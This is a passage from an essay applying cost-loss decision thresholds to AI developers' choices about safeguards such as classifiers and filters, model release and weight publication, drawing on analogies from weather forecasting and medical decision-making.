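Even a limited loss can produce a very low threshold. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. If a model's dangerous capability carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, L would rise by $80 billion and the threshold for the classifiers would fall from 1.2 per cent to 0.015 per cent. The threshold would then depend almost entirely on that one-in-a-million estimate, which nobody can check.

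A better reply to the objection is that safeguards can also do harm. A classifier might, for example, stop a researcher from finding a vaccine. If q is the probability that the safeguard itself brings about the loss, protection is worthwhile when:

C < (pe − q)L

As L grows, the cost C matters less, but the safeguard is still worthwhile only if pe is greater than q. If the danger has a probability of one in a million and the safeguard would avert half the loss, the safeguard must have less than a one-in-two-million chance of causing the same disaster. For a purely speculative danger, nobody can know whether it does. Pascal has the same problem, since he has no more reason to think that paying will bring him the happy days than that refusing will. Even when the possible loss is enormous, one needs evidence that the safeguard would reduce the danger.

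The threshold rule can also give the wrong answer for a developer with a fixed safety budget, because it compares a safeguard with doing nothing rather than with other uses of the money. If another project would avert $20 of expected harm for every dollar spent, the classifiers have to do at least as well, which raises their threshold twentyfold, from 1.2 to 24 per cent. This does not apply if the developer can pay for both.

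Martin and Pindyck (2015) raise a related problem for society as a whole in *Averting Catastrophes*. Averting all of several catastrophes may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. In an extreme case, it might be worth spending a tenth of national income to avert any one of twelve catastrophes, but no country could pay that for all twelve.

### Fifty filters

The small downsides of individual safeguards can add up in the same way. Suppose a developer has fifty filters, each of which independently refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Together they refuse about 2.5 per cent of harmless requests (1 − 0.9995^50), or one in 40. Someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about every two days, compared with every 100 days for a single filter. The total would be lower if the filters tended to refuse the same requests.

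If the filters all guard against the same danger, each one also leaves less for the next to do. In this table, L is $1 billion, each filter costs $6 million a year, and each stops half of the harm that gets past the others:

| Filter | Extra loss averted if the danger is real | Threshold for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500m | 1.2% |
| Second | $250m | 2.4% |
| Third | $125m | 4.8% |
| Fourth | $62.5m | 9.6% |
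| Fifth | $31.3m | 19.2% |

With a 10 per cent chance of danger, the developer should stop after four filters. All fifty would cost nearly $300 million and avert at most $100 million of expected harm. Yet if fifty teams each compared their own filter with no protection, every team would find a threshold of 1.2 per cent and recommend its filter.

Filters against fifty different dangers avoid this problem because each averts a separate loss. Their total cost may still grow faster than the number of filters, since a user who tolerates one wrong refusal in 2,000 requests may leave if it happens once in 40. If the harm to users rose with the square of the refusal rate, and one filter's refusals cost $5 million, fifty filters would cost $12.5 billion, not the $250 million found by adding up their separate costs. A team that tested its filter alone would miss this increase, because it would still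 measure a cost of $5 million.

The threshold rule works for accumulated safeguards if the developer measures the cost and effectiveness of each one with the others running. The developer could also limit total refusals and divide the allowed number among the filters according to their effectiveness. Sending every flagged request to a single, more careful classifier, like the second stage of Anthropic's system, would probably reduce total refusals further.

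### Adding a safeguard and releasing the model

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, L is $1 billion, and a $6 million safeguard averts 90 per cent of the loss. The threshold for the safeguard is 0.67 per cent, so the developer should clearly not release the model without it. But it does not follow that the developer should release the model with it. The expected loss that remains is:

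0.2 × (1 − 0.9) × $1 billion = $20 million

If G is the benefit of releasing the model, a guarded release is better than no release when:

G > C + p(1 − e)L

Here G has to be more than $26 million. The ladder of safeguards described earlier made the same comparison by counting the lost benefit as the cost of not releasing the model. One can also solve for the probability above which the developer should withhold the model, which is (G − C)/[(1 − e)L]. The next table uses a benefit of $50 million:

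| Share of loss averted | Add the safeguard above | Withhold the model above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 0.67% | 44% |
| 99% | 0.61% | No probability |

At 20 per cent, the developer should withhold the model if the safeguard averts half the loss and release it if the safeguard averts 90 per cent. Price makes little difference. Halving the cost of the 90 per cent safeguard would raise the limit for release only from 44 to 47 per cent. A developer that points to a cheap safeguard as a reason for release should therefore have to show how well it works.

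The choice of baseline also matters. The safeguard averts $180 million of expected harm compared with an unguarded release, but a guarded release still adds $20 million compared with not releasing the model. If the developer would not have released the model without the safeguard, adding it increases expected harm overall, which only the model's benefits can justify.

Those benefits could be very large for AI as a whole. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) estimates what one-off chance of killing everyone would be acceptable in exchange for the economic growth that AI might bring. Under a standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption (logarithmic utility), a 33 per cent chance would be acceptable. With more aversion to risk, the figure falls to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and would benefit more from extra years to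 enjoy what they have. If AI also halved death rates, even these more risk-averse people would accept a 25 per cent chance. These figures are for AI development in general, so they cannot be used to decide whether to release a particular model, but they show that the acceptable risk depends heavily on what people get in return.

### Choosing without a probability

A developer may doubt that it has a meaningful probability to compare with the threshold, given how widely the respondents in the survey about the laboratory trial disagreed. Two well-known decision rules avoid the need for a probability. Under the worst-case rule, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the minimax-regret rule, one first works out the regret for each outcome, which is how much more one pays than one would have paid after the best choice for that outcome. One then picks the option whose largest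 regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to the ladder of safeguards:

| Option | Expense if harmless | Expense if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,000m | $800m |
| Monitoring | $1m | $701m | $501m |
| Classifiers | $6m | $406m | $206m |
| Restricted access | $60m | $260m | $60m |
| No release | $200m | $200m | $200m |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer should never release the model, even if the chance of danger is one in a million. A gardener who followed this rule would cover her roses every night, even in midsummer. Anyone who follows the rule will take every measure that would be worthwhile if the danger were certain, so it is a poor guide whenever there is some evidence about how likely the danger is.

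Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer should restrict access whatever the probability of danger. In a choice between one safeguard and none, the regret is C for a false alarm and eL − C for a miss, so the rule selects the safeguard when C/(eL) is below one half. The threshold rule gives the same answer when the probability of danger is 50 per cent, so someone who adopts minimax regret because the probability is unknown is in effect assuming that value.

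Averaging the credible estimates is usually better. If 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent seem equally credible, their average is 5.05 per cent, which is high enough to justify the classifiers. Someone who picked 1 per cent, because it is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, would wrongly leave them off. High estimates should have this much influence because missing a real danger is so expensive. *When should the fire alarm go off*, an online forum post, models people who misjudge the odds of a bad event by a factor of 20 and finds that underestimating the odds can be much worse than overestimating them. For the newer classifiers, an overestimate can waste at most $6 million, but underestimating the odds by a factor of 20 can lead to an expected loss of about $92 million.

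Some people dislike not knowing the odds, even if they are happy to take risks when the odds are known. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) shows that ambiguity aversion makes doctors more willing to treat when they are unsure how likely the disease is, but less willing when they are unsure how likely the treatment is to succeed.

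Suppose the developer thinks the chance of danger is either 0.1 or 1.9 per cent and finds both equally credible. Without the classifiers, the expected loss is either $1 million or $19 million. With them, the total expected cost, including the classifiers, is either $6.5 million or $15.5 million. The classifiers raise the average total by $1 million, but a developer that dislikes ambiguity may be willing to pay this because they halve the gap between the two cases.

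Now suppose the chance of danger is known to be 2 per cent, but the classifiers may avert either 10 or 90 per cent of the loss. Without them, the expected loss is $20 million. With them, the expected total, including the cost of the classifiers, is either $24 million or $8 million. This is better on average but less predictable, so the same developer might decide against them. Because developers are usually unsure about both the danger and the safeguard, ambiguity aversion can count for or against precaution. Sevim and Felder also note that some theorists consider it irrational.

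### Attitudes to risk

Risk aversion generally lowers the threshold when protection is reliable. Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez (2008), in *Cost-Loss Decision Models with Risk Aversion*, work this out for a farmer who can pay to protect a harvest from bad weather. They assume that large losses hurt more than in proportion to their size, and derive:

p* = [exp(ρC) − 1]/[exp(ρL) − 1]

This is the cost-loss ratio with each expense replaced by a measure of how bad it is for the farmer. The number ρ represents the farmer's aversion to risk. If the harvest is worth 1 unit, losing all of it is 2.6 times as bad as losing half when ρ is 1, and 13 times as bad when ρ is 5.

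| Cost-loss ratio | Threshold with no risk aversion | ρ = 1 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 71.3% | 36.4% |

The threshold falls by the largest proportion when protection is cheap. At a ratio of 0.1, the most cautious farmer's threshold is less than a twentieth of its usual value. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, also find in medical models that risk aversion lowers the thresholds for both testing and treatment, because an effective treatment prevents the worst outcome, being ill and untreated.

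The result can reverse if protection is unreliable. Suppose the farmer's measure fails completely half the time, leaving her to bear its cost as well as the loss of the harvest. If it costs a tenth of the harvest, a risk-averse farmer with ρ of 5 should use it when the chance of bad weather is above 2.5 per cent, and a risk-neutral farmer when it is above 20 per cent. If it costs a fifth, the risk-neutral farmer should use it above 40 per cent, but the risk-averse farmer should never use it, even if bad weather is certain. For her, an even chance of avoiding a ruinous loss does not make up for the risk of adding to it. Risk aversion therefore supports cheap safeguards more strongly than expensive ones that might fail.

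The right amount of risk aversion depends on who bears the loss. A loss of $1 billion might ruin a small developer, but it is only about $3 for each person in the United States, so a government can follow the ordinary rule fairly closely for losses of this size. It has more reason to be cautious about a disaster that would make most people much poorer or kill them.

The threshold also depends on patients' values. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate it for people deciding whether to keep taking an anticoagulant after a first blood clot. They estimate that the drug carries a 4.8 per cent risk of major bleeding and prevents 81.2 per cent of further clots. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9 per cent. Most patients think a bleed is about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 per cent. Some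 would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3 per cent. All of these patients can follow the ordinary rule if they use their own judgement of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

Regret can also change the threshold. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, add the pain of choosing wrongly and the pleasure of choosing rightly to the medical model. They show that this lowers the threshold if treatment helps the sick more than it harms the healthy and if a regret twice as large counts more than twice as much. In their numerical example, the threshold falls from 31 to 20 per cent, so a person with a 25 per cent chance of serious illness would seek treatment only if they were sensitive to regret.

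Doctors may behave this way. *How do physicians decide to treat* compared the choices of 41 physicians with the thresholds from several models. In a high-risk case of pulmonary embolism, 39 per cent of them agreed with the ordinary threshold and 76 per cent with one that included regret. In a low-risk case, the figures were 100 and 90 per cent. These results do not show that doctors should decide this way. A patient's regret is part of how the treatment affects her, so she can reasonably count it. Managers deciding how to protect the public have less excuse for counting their own regret, for the same reason that a forecaster should not let the fear of embarrassment determine a warning.

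### Acting now or waiting

The original threshold rule assumed a single decision that has to be made immediately. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend it to a person organising an event on Saturday. She can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more if she cancels then. If she goes ahead and the weather is bad, she loses L. Writing C₂ for the cost of cancelling on Thursday and C₁ for the cost on Friday, she should cancel on Thursday only if:

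C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Here p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will lead her to cancel, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if it does not. The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting. If cancelling costs the same on both days, she has no reason to cancel early.

Suppose a planner can cancel for $50 on Thursday or $100 on Friday, and would lose $1,000 to bad weather if she went ahead. On Thursday the chance of bad weather is 8 per cent, above the ordinary threshold of 50/1,000, or 5 per cent, so under the rule she would cancel. But she also knows that Friday's forecast has a one-in-five chance of showing a 35 per cent risk, and will otherwise show 1.25 per cent. If she waits and cancels only if the risk is 35 per cent, she can expect to pay $20 for cancelling and lose $10 to bad weather. That total of $30 is less than the $50 for cancelling on Thursday. If Friday's forecast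 were certain to repeat the 8 per cent, she would go ahead and expect to lose $80, so she should cancel on Thursday.

Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on 2,500 simulated sets of forecasts. When cancelling on Friday cost a tenth of the loss and cancelling on Thursday cost half as much as on Friday, their rule gave a lower average expense than using the ordinary rule on both days. When cancelling on Friday cost half the loss, the two methods did equally well. The value of waiting may therefore matter most when protection is cheap. However, Friday's forecasts were much more accurate than Thursday's in the simulation, and the difference is usually smaller in reality.

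The organiser suffers no harm between Thursday and Friday, but a model already in use can do harm while its developer studies it. With a safeguard such as a classifier, the developer doesn't have to choose between protection and better information, because it can switch the classifier on, continue testing, and switch it off if the model proves harmless. A month of use costs about $500,000 at the newer classifiers' rate of $6 million a year. The ordinary rule is then nearly right, apart from the cost of building the classifier, which the developer cannot recover.

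Publishing a model's weights is different because nobody can recall them once people have made copies. Suppose publication would bring $100 million in benefits over five years, and $20 million of this would come in the first six months. The model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over the five years. A six-month study would show whether it is dangerous. The developer could also offer the model on its own servers during the study and withdraw it if necessary. To keep the comparison simple, the table leaves out the cost of safeguards and assumes that access through the developer's servers is as useful as having the weights:

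| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if dangerous | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $100m | −$900m | $50m |
| Study first, then publish if harmless | $80m | $0 | $76m |
| Offer access now, withdraw if dangerous | $100m | −$80m | $91m |

Waiting for the study is better than publishing immediately whenever the probability is above about 2.2 per cent, because waiting leaves room to change one's mind. The ordinary rule, however, would allow immediate publication at any probability below 10 per cent, since the expected harm would then be less than the benefit. Even if the study missed a fifth of dangerous models, waiting would still be better than publishing now, though its expected value would fall from $76 million to about $67 million.

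Offering access is the best choice in this example because the developer gets the benefits immediately and can limit the harm to six months. This advantage would shrink if researchers needed the weights for their work, or if attackers could learn enough in six months to do most of the damage later. The developer also has to be willing to withdraw a model that customers depend on.

Safeguards can also be hard to reverse. A developer can switch off a classifier in a day, but a legislature may take years to repeal a requirement to use one. If a safeguard costs $6 million a year and would probably stay in place for five years after everyone knew it was unnecessary, a false alarm would waste another $30 million. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest when a safeguard is both cheap and easy to remove. A law that requires a safeguard can preserve some of this advantage by including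 an expiration date.
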